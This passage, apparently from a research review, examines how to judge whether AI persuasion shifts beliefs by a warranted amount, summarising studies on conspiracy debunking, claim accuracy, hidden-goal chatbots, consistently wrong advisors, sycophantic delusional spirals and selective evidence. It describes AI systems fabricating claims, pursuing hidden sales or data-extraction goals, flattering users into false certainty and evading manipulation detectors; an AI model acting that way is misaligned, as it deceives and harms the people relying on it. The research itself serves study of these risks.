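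| The AI chats about something unrelated | 203 | 1.4 |

Only the ban on facts clearly weakened the effect, by 7.2 points after adjusting for starting beliefs (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4). The AI still told these participants that their theory was false, but it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead, and 91% of its opening messages asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. A language model rated rapport in the transcripts as high without facts as with them, so friendliness alone can't explain most of the usual effect.

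This is good evidence that the change in belief depends on the facts and arguments the AI gives. People who had changed their minds also mostly credited the AI's facts and logic when they wrote about it afterwards. But Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the ban removed several things at once, including sources and precise details. People may have been persuaded partly by how well documented the case looked.

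The experiment doesn't show that people changed their beliefs by the right amount. Someone who treats every piece of evidence as twice as strong as it is will also move further when the AI uses facts. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that if people made an error, they moved too little. In the first row of the table, belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6, as a Bayesian's would after seeing evidence against the theory with a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. If the AI's case was as strong as the careful bus-lane study, with a ratio of 20, belief should have fallen to 17%. The 14.6-point fall in the second experiment corresponds to a ratio of 2.1. People's responses also varied a lot around these averages. In the first experiment, leaving out the version without facts, 45% of those who explained their reaction had not lowered their rating at all.

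In the version with short replies, the AI made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. If the claims were independent and equally strong, the shift in log-odds should be a third smaller, and belief should fall by about 7 points instead of 10.9. It fell by 13.8, and the interval for the difference between the versions excludes a reduction in the effect as large as the calculation predicts. Perhaps the extra claims repeated or padded the others, in which case a Bayesian would ignore them too. Or perhaps people respond to the presence of evidence and largely ignore how much there is. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

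The single-message version is the closest match in these experiments to the plain-text comparison in the previous section. It had about 79% of the full conversation's effect, so the back-and-forth contributed little. But the message was not a copy of the facts from the chat, so part of the remaining 21% could come from evidence that only the chat contained.

In a pooled analysis of 2,594 people, those who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, by 2.1 points for each step on a seven-point trust scale. A Bayesian would also update more on a source they trusted more, but this result doesn't show whether the trust was deserved. Telling people that the AI intended to change their minds reduced the effect by less than 2 points, which could easily be chance. A careful listener should probably discount an advocate's evidence, but the experiment was too small to detect a modest discount.

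The study lacks a measure of how strong the AI's counterevidence was. The researchers sorted the AI's claims by type, such as "specific empirical" or "moral/political", but a claim's type doesn't determine its likelihood ratio. Rebuttals are also hard to rate, because many only cancel evidence that the believer was already counting. For example, the AI claimed that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge to hold it out. Suppose a believer had seen the flag apparently waving, and thought this four times as likely if the landing was faked. Learning about the rod should bring that ratio down to 1 and divide her odds by 4, taking her confidence that the landing was faked from 80% to 50%. But if she had never thought about the flag, learning about the rod should barely change her confidence. Costello and colleagues asked people what evidence they found compelling, so a follow-up could also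 ask how confident they would be without each piece.

### More claims, fewer of them true

Hackenburg and colleagues' British study has no usable priors because it measured agreement with political opinions, but it has unusually good data on what the AI told people. The researchers used language models to count 466,769 checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations on 707 issues and to rate each claim's accuracy. On a sample, these ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

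The AI was more persuasive in versions of the experiment where it made more claims, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but the most persuasive versions were less accurate. When the researchers had a second model choose whichever reply it predicted would persuade best, the open models they had trained for conversation became 2.3 points more persuasive, and the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.2 points. The researchers estimate that combining all the most effective techniques would give an effect of 15.9 points, with 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average across versions of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

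Instructing the AI to fabricate did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test of whether falsehoods persuade, because the instructions raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Among versions that made the same total number of claims, those with more false claims weren't more persuasive either.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,978 conversations in which AI models competed with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds,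 its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its 4-point lead over coached debaters disappeared.

Someone who can't check claims has to treat true and false ones alike, so doing that isn't in itself a failure of reasoning. But she should discount them all according to how often such claims are false, and neither study asked listeners how often they thought that was. To compute a warranted posterior, the researchers would also need to replace the political opinion with a factual question and ask listeners how probable a given answer is. A panel could then rate how strongly the AI's claims bear on that answer.

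The effect on opinions also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect was 12.9 points right after the conversation and 1.9 points at the follow-up. People who have learned a relevant fact and still remember it have no reason to return to their old opinion, so a drop this large suggests that people forgot the claims, heard the other side, or overstated their change of mind on the day. The effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted better, though it was followed for only two months.

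### What false claims do to the benchmark

A benchmark that takes the AI's evidence at face value can make a dishonest conversation look harmless. Suppose a chatbot makes five independent claims in favour of the bus lanes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 if it is true. Together they have a ratio of 7.6, which takes someone from 30% to 76%. A participant who believes all five and reports 76% has an updating coefficient of 1, even if the claims are false.

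Now suppose two of the five claims are false, close to the 38% rate that Hackenburg and colleagues found for one version of GPT-4o when it was instructed to use facts and evidence. The three true claims warrant only 59% confidence, so 17 points of the participant's confidence rest on the false ones. A second participant who recognises the two false claims, ignores them and correctly stops at 59% gets a coefficient of 0.6, which looks like under-updating.

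Even 59% is too high for a listener who knows that the chatbot is unreliable but can't tell which claims are false. Suppose each supporting fact has a 60% chance of existing if the lanes work and a 40% chance if they don't, and that when a fact doesn't exist, the chatbot invents it 57% of the time. About 40% of the chatbot's claims will then be false. By the earlier formula for invented evidence, each claim has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, and all five together justify a belief of only 43%.

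As with the invented study, the right figure depends on what the participant knew about the chatbot. It is 76% if she had no reason to doubt the chatbot, 59% if she could spot the false claims, and 43% if she knew only its error rate. Researchers who report only one figure should say which of these participants it applies to. Hackenburg and colleagues' accuracy ratings would provide most of the information for the 59% calculation if somebody also rated the strength of each claim.

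### Hidden incentives and manipulation detectors

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how beliefs change when people ask a chatbot for advice and may not expect it to argue for anything. Using a framework called PUPPET, the study had 1,035 people in the US and the UK choose a practical question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rate a related statement from 0 to 100, such as "Investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial". They then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. In some conditions the model had a hidden goal, and in some it used a profile of the participant. Harmful goals included selling something, extracting personal data and making the user dependent on the AI, and each had a counterpart meant to benefit the user.

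Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, counting rises and falls alike, but the median change was near zero. Shen and colleagues then tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulation could predict how much each person's rating changed. They had GPT-4o apply four methods to the transcripts, which produced nine scores. Only one score, a 1-to-5 rating of overall persuasiveness, had a statistically significant correlation with the size of the change (0.14). The other eight correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04.

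This result is easy to overinterpret. Part of the belief change that the detectors failed to predict is probably careless reporting. With the slider error assumed earlier (a standard deviation of 10 points), two ratings of an unchanged belief will differ by about 11 points on average, and no analysis of the transcript could predict that difference. Shen and colleagues also point out that detecting a tactic and predicting its effect are different tasks. By the Bayesian standard, a good detector should predict only the unwarranted part of the belief change. If the AI's honest arguments caused most of the change, the output of a perfect manipulation detector could have almost no correlation with the total change.

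The researchers next asked four language models to predict each participant's final rating, and the predicted changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual ones. They take this as a sign that the conversation contains information about how far someone will move. It may, but the models also saw the starting rating, which helps by itself because someone at 95 has much more room to fall than to rise. The best model's typical error was about 20 points, and guessing the average change for everyone would have done almost as well, since the changes had a standard deviation of about 22.

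Shen and colleagues measured confidence as well as belief, but the benchmark needs a different kind of statement. "Overworking can improve life outcomes", another of their examples, is true if it has ever happened to anyone, so a meaningful probability is hard to assign, as is the strength of an argument for it. A narrower question, such as whether a particular investment will beat a savings account over five years, would fix this. The researchers would then need likelihoods for the AI's advice, given what participants assumed about its motives. They told participants about the hidden goal at the end of the study, so they could easily ask for a third rating after that. If someone moves from 40% to 60% in the chat and then back to 45%, most of the change depended on believing that the advice was disinterested. Some people would overcorrect out of embarrassment or annoyance, so the third rating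 would be an imperfect measure.

### Following an assistant that is always wrong

Unlike the hidden-goal study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with correct answers. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts and rated their confidence, then discussed five of the questions with an advisor. The advisor was usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the AI was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants adopted its answer to the fifth question.

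| Experiment and last question | Feedback after each chat | AI right on all four earlier questions | AI right on two | AI wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participant sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: participant sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

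Without feedback, people followed an assistant that had always been wrong as readily as one that had always been right. The design gave them almost no way to tell the two apart, so the result is weak evidence of poor reasoning. For each participant, the researchers picked two early questions that she had confidently got right and two that she had confidently got wrong. An assistant that was always right therefore agreed with her twice and disagreed twice, and so did one that was always wrong. A Bayesian who couldn't judge the arguments themselves would trust both assistants equally.

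People did learn from feedback, though in the first experiment 61% still followed the AI after it had failed four times. Whether that was unreasonable depends on what they thought of the advisor beforehand. Participants were only slightly confident in their own answers to the last question, so they gave the AI's answer about a 40% chance of being right. Biswas and colleagues represent a person's prior opinion of an advisor as a set of imaginary past answers. Suppose someone starts with no idea of the advisor's accuracy, as if she had seen it give one right answer and one wrong. After four more wrong answers, she should expect it to be right one time in six. Its recommendation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which should lower her belief in its answer from 40% to 12%.

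But someone used to good chatbots might start as if she had seen nine right answers and one wrong. Four failures bring the record to nine right out of 14, so the AI's next recommendation still has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and raises her belief to about 55%. A perfect Bayesian with her starting opinion would follow the AI again. The missing measurements are therefore each participant's opinion of the advisor before the first chat, how firmly she held it, and the strength of the advisor's arguments. Jones and colleagues did ask about the advisor afterwards. In the first experiment, people noticed how often it had been wrong but couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or deliberately misleading. This matters because a Bayesian should ignore a source that is wrong by accident but treat one that is reliably wrong on purpose as evidence for the opposite answer.

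The belief changes in the third experiment are harder to justify. Participants were about 95% confident in a correct answer, which left a probability of about 3% for the AI's answer. Making that answer more likely than not requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 35, yet between 38% and 48% of people switched to it when they had no feedback. Only 16% to 19% switched after a message that stated the AI's answer without reasons, so much of the effect came from the conversation. The confidence ratings may be a poor guide to the real priors, though, since participants had answered only about half of the original 30 questions correctly and their average confidence was much higher.

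The AI was only sometimes more persuasive when its answer was true. In the first experiment, where people were unsure of their answers, it persuaded them slightly more often with false answers (82%) than with true ones (76%), a difference that could be chance. In the fourth, where people were sure, GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. Other participants acting as the advisor succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones.

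These success rates can be used as the likelihoods of being convinced. On such questions, GPT-5 convinces people 78% of the time when its answer is true and 63% of the time when it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Someone who thought the answer as likely true as false should be only 55% sure of it after being convinced. For a human advisor, the ratio is about 2, which would justify being 66% sure.

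## Can an AI mislead someone who updates perfectly?

Someone who knew that GPT-5 convinces people almost as often when it is wrong as when it is right could allow for this and end up exactly as confident as Bayes' rule requires. But even if her beliefs matched this benchmark perfectly, an AI could steer her decisions by controlling which evidence she sees, or make her sure of something false if she misunderstands how it picks that evidence.

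### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses. The law requires him to report everything he finds truthfully.

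Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result then has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which raises the judge's belief in guilt from 30% to exactly 50%, and she convicts. Any other result proves innocence, so she convicts 60% of defendants overall.

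The judge knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation, and she updates on its results without error. Her belief in guilt is 50% in 60 cases and 0% in the other 40, which averages to her prior of 30%, as Bayesian updating requires. But half of the people she convicts are innocent, and she is right about 70 defendants out of 100, no more than if she had acquitted everyone.

The prosecutor succeeds because he loses nothing when a result lowers the judge's belief from 30% to 0%, since she would have acquitted anyway. His success rate can't exceed her prior belief divided by the belief at which she convicts, which here is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If she convicted only at 90%, he could win at most a third of his cases. People who act on a slight leaning are therefore easier to steer than people who wait until they are sure.

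A company that decides what its chatbot looks up is in a similar position to the prosecutor. Suppose it wants residents to sign a petition in favour of the bus lanes, and residents sign once they think it at least 50% likely that the lanes work. The careful study would raise a resident's belief from 30% to above 50% in only 27% of cities. A cruder study with the same error rates as the prosecutor's investigation would get signatures in 60% of cities, so the company would prefer it. The chatbot could report either study honestly and in full, and every resident would finish at the warranted posterior.

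Researchers might be able to detect this kind of steering by recording decisions as well as beliefs across many claims, then checking whether final beliefs cluster just above the point at which people act. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge either certain of innocence or exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Real evidence is rarely so finely tuned and people's reports are noisy, so the cluster could be hard to see.

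Departing from Bayes' rule can make people easier or harder to steer. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) extends the analysis to people who update wrongly. By their method, a judge with an updating coefficient of 0.5 would convict at most 43% of defendants, because she would need evidence that warrants 70% confidence in guilt before she reached 50%. A judge with a coefficient of 2 would convict up to 76%. Under-updating protects the judge in this example, but de Clippel and Zhang prove that within a broad class of updating rules, no rule, including Bayes' rule, is better than another in every situation. A coefficient of 1 therefore doesn't show that someone is hard to steer.

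### A chatbot that agrees with its user

Unlike the prosecutor, who wants a particular verdict, a chatbot can lead people to false beliefs merely by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates how this could happen, to explain cases in which people became sure of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. One of these people was Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to think he was trapped in a false universe and, on a chatbot's advice, took more ketamine and cut off his family.

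In the simulation, vaccines are safe, but the simulated user starts out only 50% confident of this. Each round, she states a view drawn at random according to her current belief, so if she is 70% confident that they are safe, she says "safe" 70% of the time. The chatbot then sees two new facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth and so a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim will most strengthen the view she just stated, even if the claim is false. The user assumes that every reply is impartial and updates by Bayes' rule.

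Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted the conversations in which the user at any point became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. A user who starts at 50% needs 12 more reports of danger than of safety to reach 99%.

False certainty almost never occurred with an impartial chatbot, and the model's likelihoods imply a rate below 0.8%. It occurred in half of the conversations with a chatbot that always flattered, because the replies depended only on the user's opinions, which were as likely to drift one way as the other. Even when 10% of replies were sycophantic, false certainty was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Invented facts explain only part of this increase. A chatbot that invented facts at random, whatever the user thought,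 caused false certainty less often than a sycophantic chatbot did when both gave such replies at the same rate, for every rate above zero.

The researchers then allowed the chatbot to state only true facts. False certainty became less common, but it still rose with the share of sycophantic replies, and a 10% share again made a significant difference. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports her 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that can choose between two true facts reports a supportive one 64% of the time. If more than about 42% of replies are sycophantic, a user who is nearly sure of the false view will hear more evidence for it than against it, and her belief will reinforce itself. For a chatbot that can invent facts, the threshold is about 17%. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), which models sycophancy with stochastic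 differential equations, also finds a threshold beyond which the feedback strengthens what the user already believed.

Warning the user that the chatbot may flatter her helped more. In this version, she doesn't know how often it does so, starts out thinking every rate equally likely, and learns about the rate and the vaccines together. PPC Land, a news site about advertising, reports that the paper's chart for these users runs only to 1.5%, compared with 60% for users who suspect nothing. False certainty was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Beyond that it fell, because constant flattery is easy to notice. When the chatbot also had to stick to true facts, false certainty stayed above the impartial level from 20% upwards, and informed users were misled more often than by chatbots that invented facts. Chandra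 and colleagues suspect that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions.

Informed users can only rarely become 99% sure of a false claim. A Bayesian who has the right picture of her source is wrong at most 1% of the time when she is 99% sure. So if she starts at 50% and the claim is false, she can reach 99% no more than about 1% of the time, averaged over the rates of flattery she thinks possible. On average, flattery can therefore add only a few tenths of a percentage point to the rate that chance alone produces with an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase matters at the scale of a billion users.

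The 50% rate, by contrast, comes from users who wrongly think the chatbot is impartial. Such a user updates perfectly according to the likelihoods she assumes. But a chatbot that always flatters would give the same replies whether or not vaccines are safe, so the true likelihood ratio of its replies is 1, and her belief should have stayed at 50%.

No people took part in these simulations. The simulated user has only one source of information, and the researchers chose the numbers arbitrarily, though they report that the pattern doesn't depend much on those choices. The Decoder, an AI news site, notes that the model reduces complex beliefs to a binary question and that nobody knows how often such spirals happen to real people.

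Real chatbots also do more than select facts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages in its participants' logs ascribed grand significance to the user, and that chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's view. Praise is very weak evidence that an idea is true, so some of the belief change in real spirals probably comes from over-updating, which a model of a perfect Bayesian leaves out.

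### Agreeable examples treated as independent evidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a chatbot that picks examples to fit what the user already thinks, while the user treats them as independent samples of the world. Suppose the bus-lane participant, who thinks there is a 30% chance that the lanes work, tells such a chatbot her view. On 30% of occasions she says that they work, and the chatbot offers the kind of evidence that would exist if they did, so its traffic count is favourable 80% of the time. On the other 70% she says that they don't, and the count is favourable 40% of the time. Overall, she hears a favourable count 52% of the time, exactly as often as she would expect from an honest source, so her average belief stays at 30%.

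Batista and Griffiths prove in general that the users' average belief stays the same, however many rounds follow. The users as a group learn nothing, while each of them grows more certain. If the conversations went on long enough, 30% of the people who started at 30% would become certain that the lanes work and 70% that they don't, whether or not the lanes work. Their beliefs would pass Augenblick and Rabin's comparison of movement with uncertainty reduction, because the evidence arrives just as often as they expect, so their belief reports would not reveal that the chatbot was misleading them.

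The researchers tested the idea on 557 people recruited through Prolific, using a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them a new sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

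| What the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever it chose without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Random sequences led to five times as many discoveries as the ordinary chatbot, which raised confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants but none about sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. Some comparisons are less certain. The difference in discoveries between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance, and 16% of those who saw random sequences left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw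 confirming ones.

The experiment doesn't show whether participants followed Bayes' rule. Suppose someone guesses that the numbers go up in twos and then sees 8-10-12. If she thinks the chatbot draws sequences at random from those the rule allows, she should become almost certain, since only one in 2,450 random draws of three different even numbers up to 100 goes up in twos. If she realises the chatbot is fitting its examples to her guess, her confidence should barely change. To compute a benchmark, the researchers would have had to ask participants how they thought the chatbot chose its sequences.

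### Choosing facts and prompting memories

A persuader can also mislead with true facts without following the user's opinions. Suppose there are ten independent studies of the bus lanes, each with a 60% chance of a favourable result if the lanes work and a 40% chance if they don't. Five are favourable and five aren't, so they cancel out, and someone who starts at 30% should stay there. If a chatbot describes only the five favourable studies, it presents evidence as strong as the five claims in the earlier example, so a participant who reports 76% matches the benchmark.

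In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) proves that the general problem of finding a selection of facts that will raise a listener's belief above some threshold is NP-complete, meaning that solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, can take impractically long to find. The problem is hard because each fact can change what the others mean, as when the dates of a traffic count show that it wasn't taken during the school holidays.

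A listener can therefore easily follow a persuasive selection of facts, even though she might never have assembled it herself or found an equally persuasive one for the other side. This is a worst-case result, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is easy in simple cases, such as the ten studies. In harder cases, an AI that can search through many combinations of facts might have a large advantage over the listener.

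An AI can change beliefs without supplying any facts, by prompting people to recall some of what they already know. *Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) models a person who knows that prompting makes favourable memories easier to recall and corrects for it. Suppose her belief starts at 50% and she has one memory of travelling since the lanes opened. The journey was either quick or slow, and the memory has a 70% chance of pointing to the truth. Without prompting, she has a 50% chance of recalling it. A chatbot that asks about quick journeys raises that chance to 80% if her journey was quick and lowers it to 20% if it was slow.

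She now recalls a quick journey 40% of the time instead of 25%, which raises her belief to 70%. She recalls a slow one 10% of the time, which lowers it to 30%. The other half of the time she recalls nothing, and her belief falls to 38% because a quick journey would probably have come to mind. Her average belief across the three cases is still 50%.

Prompting therefore backfires on people with few memories, but it works on people with many. Leung's person doesn't know how much she has forgotten, so she estimates it from how many memories people usually have. If she has far more than usual, she recalls plenty of favourable memories and underestimates how many unfavourable ones she has missed. If the prompting is strong enough, she becomes almost certain of something false. As with the sum about commuters, her whole change in belief would count as unwarranted under the benchmark, although she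 applied Bayes' rule correctly to what she remembered.

### Modelling how the source chose its evidence

Researchers can build the AI's selection of evidence into the likelihoods. If the chatbot left out no studies, the five favourable ones it mentions should raise the participant's belief from 30% to 76%. If she knows that it looked at ten studies and mentions only the favourable ones, she can infer that the other five were unfavourable and stay at 30%. If it looked at 20 and found only five favourable, her belief should fall below 1%.

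The researcher therefore has to know how many facts the chatbot examined and how it chose among them. Search logs could provide the number. How it chose is harder to determine, but researchers could run the chatbot many times on claims known to be true or false and count how often it produces an equally strong case for each.

Few chatbot users know any of this, but Little (2023), an overview of formal models of persuasion, considers only listeners who understand the speaker's strategy. As with the invented study, a benchmark that includes the AI's true selection rule tests the AI rather than the participant's reasoning. It also detects no problem in the prosecutor's case, because the judge knows the selection rule and allows for it exactly.

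### Presented evidence and total evidence

Another standard is the posterior that all the relevant evidence would warrant. In the example with ten studies, the evidence the AI presented warrants 76%, while all the evidence warrants 30%. The participant updated correctly on what she was shown, but the AI's omissions left her belief 46 points higher than full information would have.

For this calculation, the researcher has to decide what counts as "all the relevant evidence". They could use everything the chatbot retrieved during the conversation, or the studies in a published review, and the answer may depend on which they choose. Someone then has to rate every item and work out which ones depend on each other, which is much more work than rating the few that the chatbot mentioned.

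A gap isn't proof of manipulation, because any short answer leaves things out. An impartial chatbot that summarises ten studies by describing three will sometimes make the lanes look better than they are and sometimes worse, and these errors should roughly cancel across many claims, whereas a persuader's omissions all favour the side it is arguing for. Researchers could test for persuasion by having the same model argue for a claim, argue against it and inform people about it, then comparing the direction of the gaps.

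Even a total-evidence benchmark fails to detect that the prosecutor misled the judge if it counts only evidence that exists. He reported everything he found, but nobody ran the tests that would have cleared the 30 innocent defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply their model to lobbying groups that choose which studies to fund, so evidence can be missing in the same way before a chatbot is involved. To detect this, the researcher would have to include evidence that somebody could easily have gathered but didn't, which takes a lot of guesswork.

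### Whether beliefs became more accurate

When researchers know the truth, they can check whether a conversation brought people closer to it, without calculating likelihoods. Batista and Griffiths could do this because they had invented the rule. This check would detect a chatbot that always flatters, since its users become more confident without becoming more likely to be right.

A benchmark that scores only the accuracy of beliefs would not detect the prosecutor's manipulation. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a judge who stays at 30% scores 79 points on average, and one who hears the results of the prosecutor's investigation scores 85. Her beliefs are more accurate because she now knows for certain that 40 of the 100 defendants are innocent, but her verdicts are no better. Researchers would have to score decisions as well as beliefs, and compare both with the results of an honest and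 thorough investigation, which would give 100 points and no wrong verdicts.

Studies also have to measure accuracy over a balanced set of claims. An AI that argued people out of everything they believed would look helpful in a study of conspiracy theories, where most of the beliefs are false. A flattering AI that reinforced whatever people believed would look helpful in a study where most participants start out right. Accuracy also doesn't show that people reasoned well, because they could have accepted an empty slogan that happens to be true.

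### Deliberative polls as a stand-in for full information

None of these standards works well for questions with no agreed true answer, such as whether to raise taxes. For these, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing the influence of AI with that of deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change in their answers estimates how public opinion would shift if people had the time and information to consider the matter properly.

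The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as voting rules, energy, taxes and how chatbots should behave. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, either about a group of these proposals or, in the control group, about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, both on the political proposals (p = 0.02) and on those about chatbots (p = 0.01), with no sign of this in the control group.

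The polls had also brought people closer together, but the chatbots didn't. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 in the polls and was almost unchanged after the chats (+0.03). The spread of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the chats, though the rise was not significantly larger than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot contradicts people less than a neighbour with opposing politics does, but they didn't test this.

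Using a deliberative poll as a stand-in for full information avoids having to assign likelihood ratios. But the comparison uses average changes across proposals, so it can't show whether any one participant changed her mind for good reasons. Correlation also ignores the size of the changes, so an AI that moved everyone three times as far as deliberation does could match the polls just as closely. Counting the proposals that win majorities would be a stricter test. A chatbot that worked like the prosecutor would win majorities for 60% of proposals, compared with 30% after deliberation.

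The polls have their own selection problem because, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials. They add that a model could depart from a poll because it gave people better information, so they recommend investigating large differences one by one and advise against training models to match the polls. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Anyone who wanted to use this standard for the bus lanes would first have to hold a deliberative poll about them.
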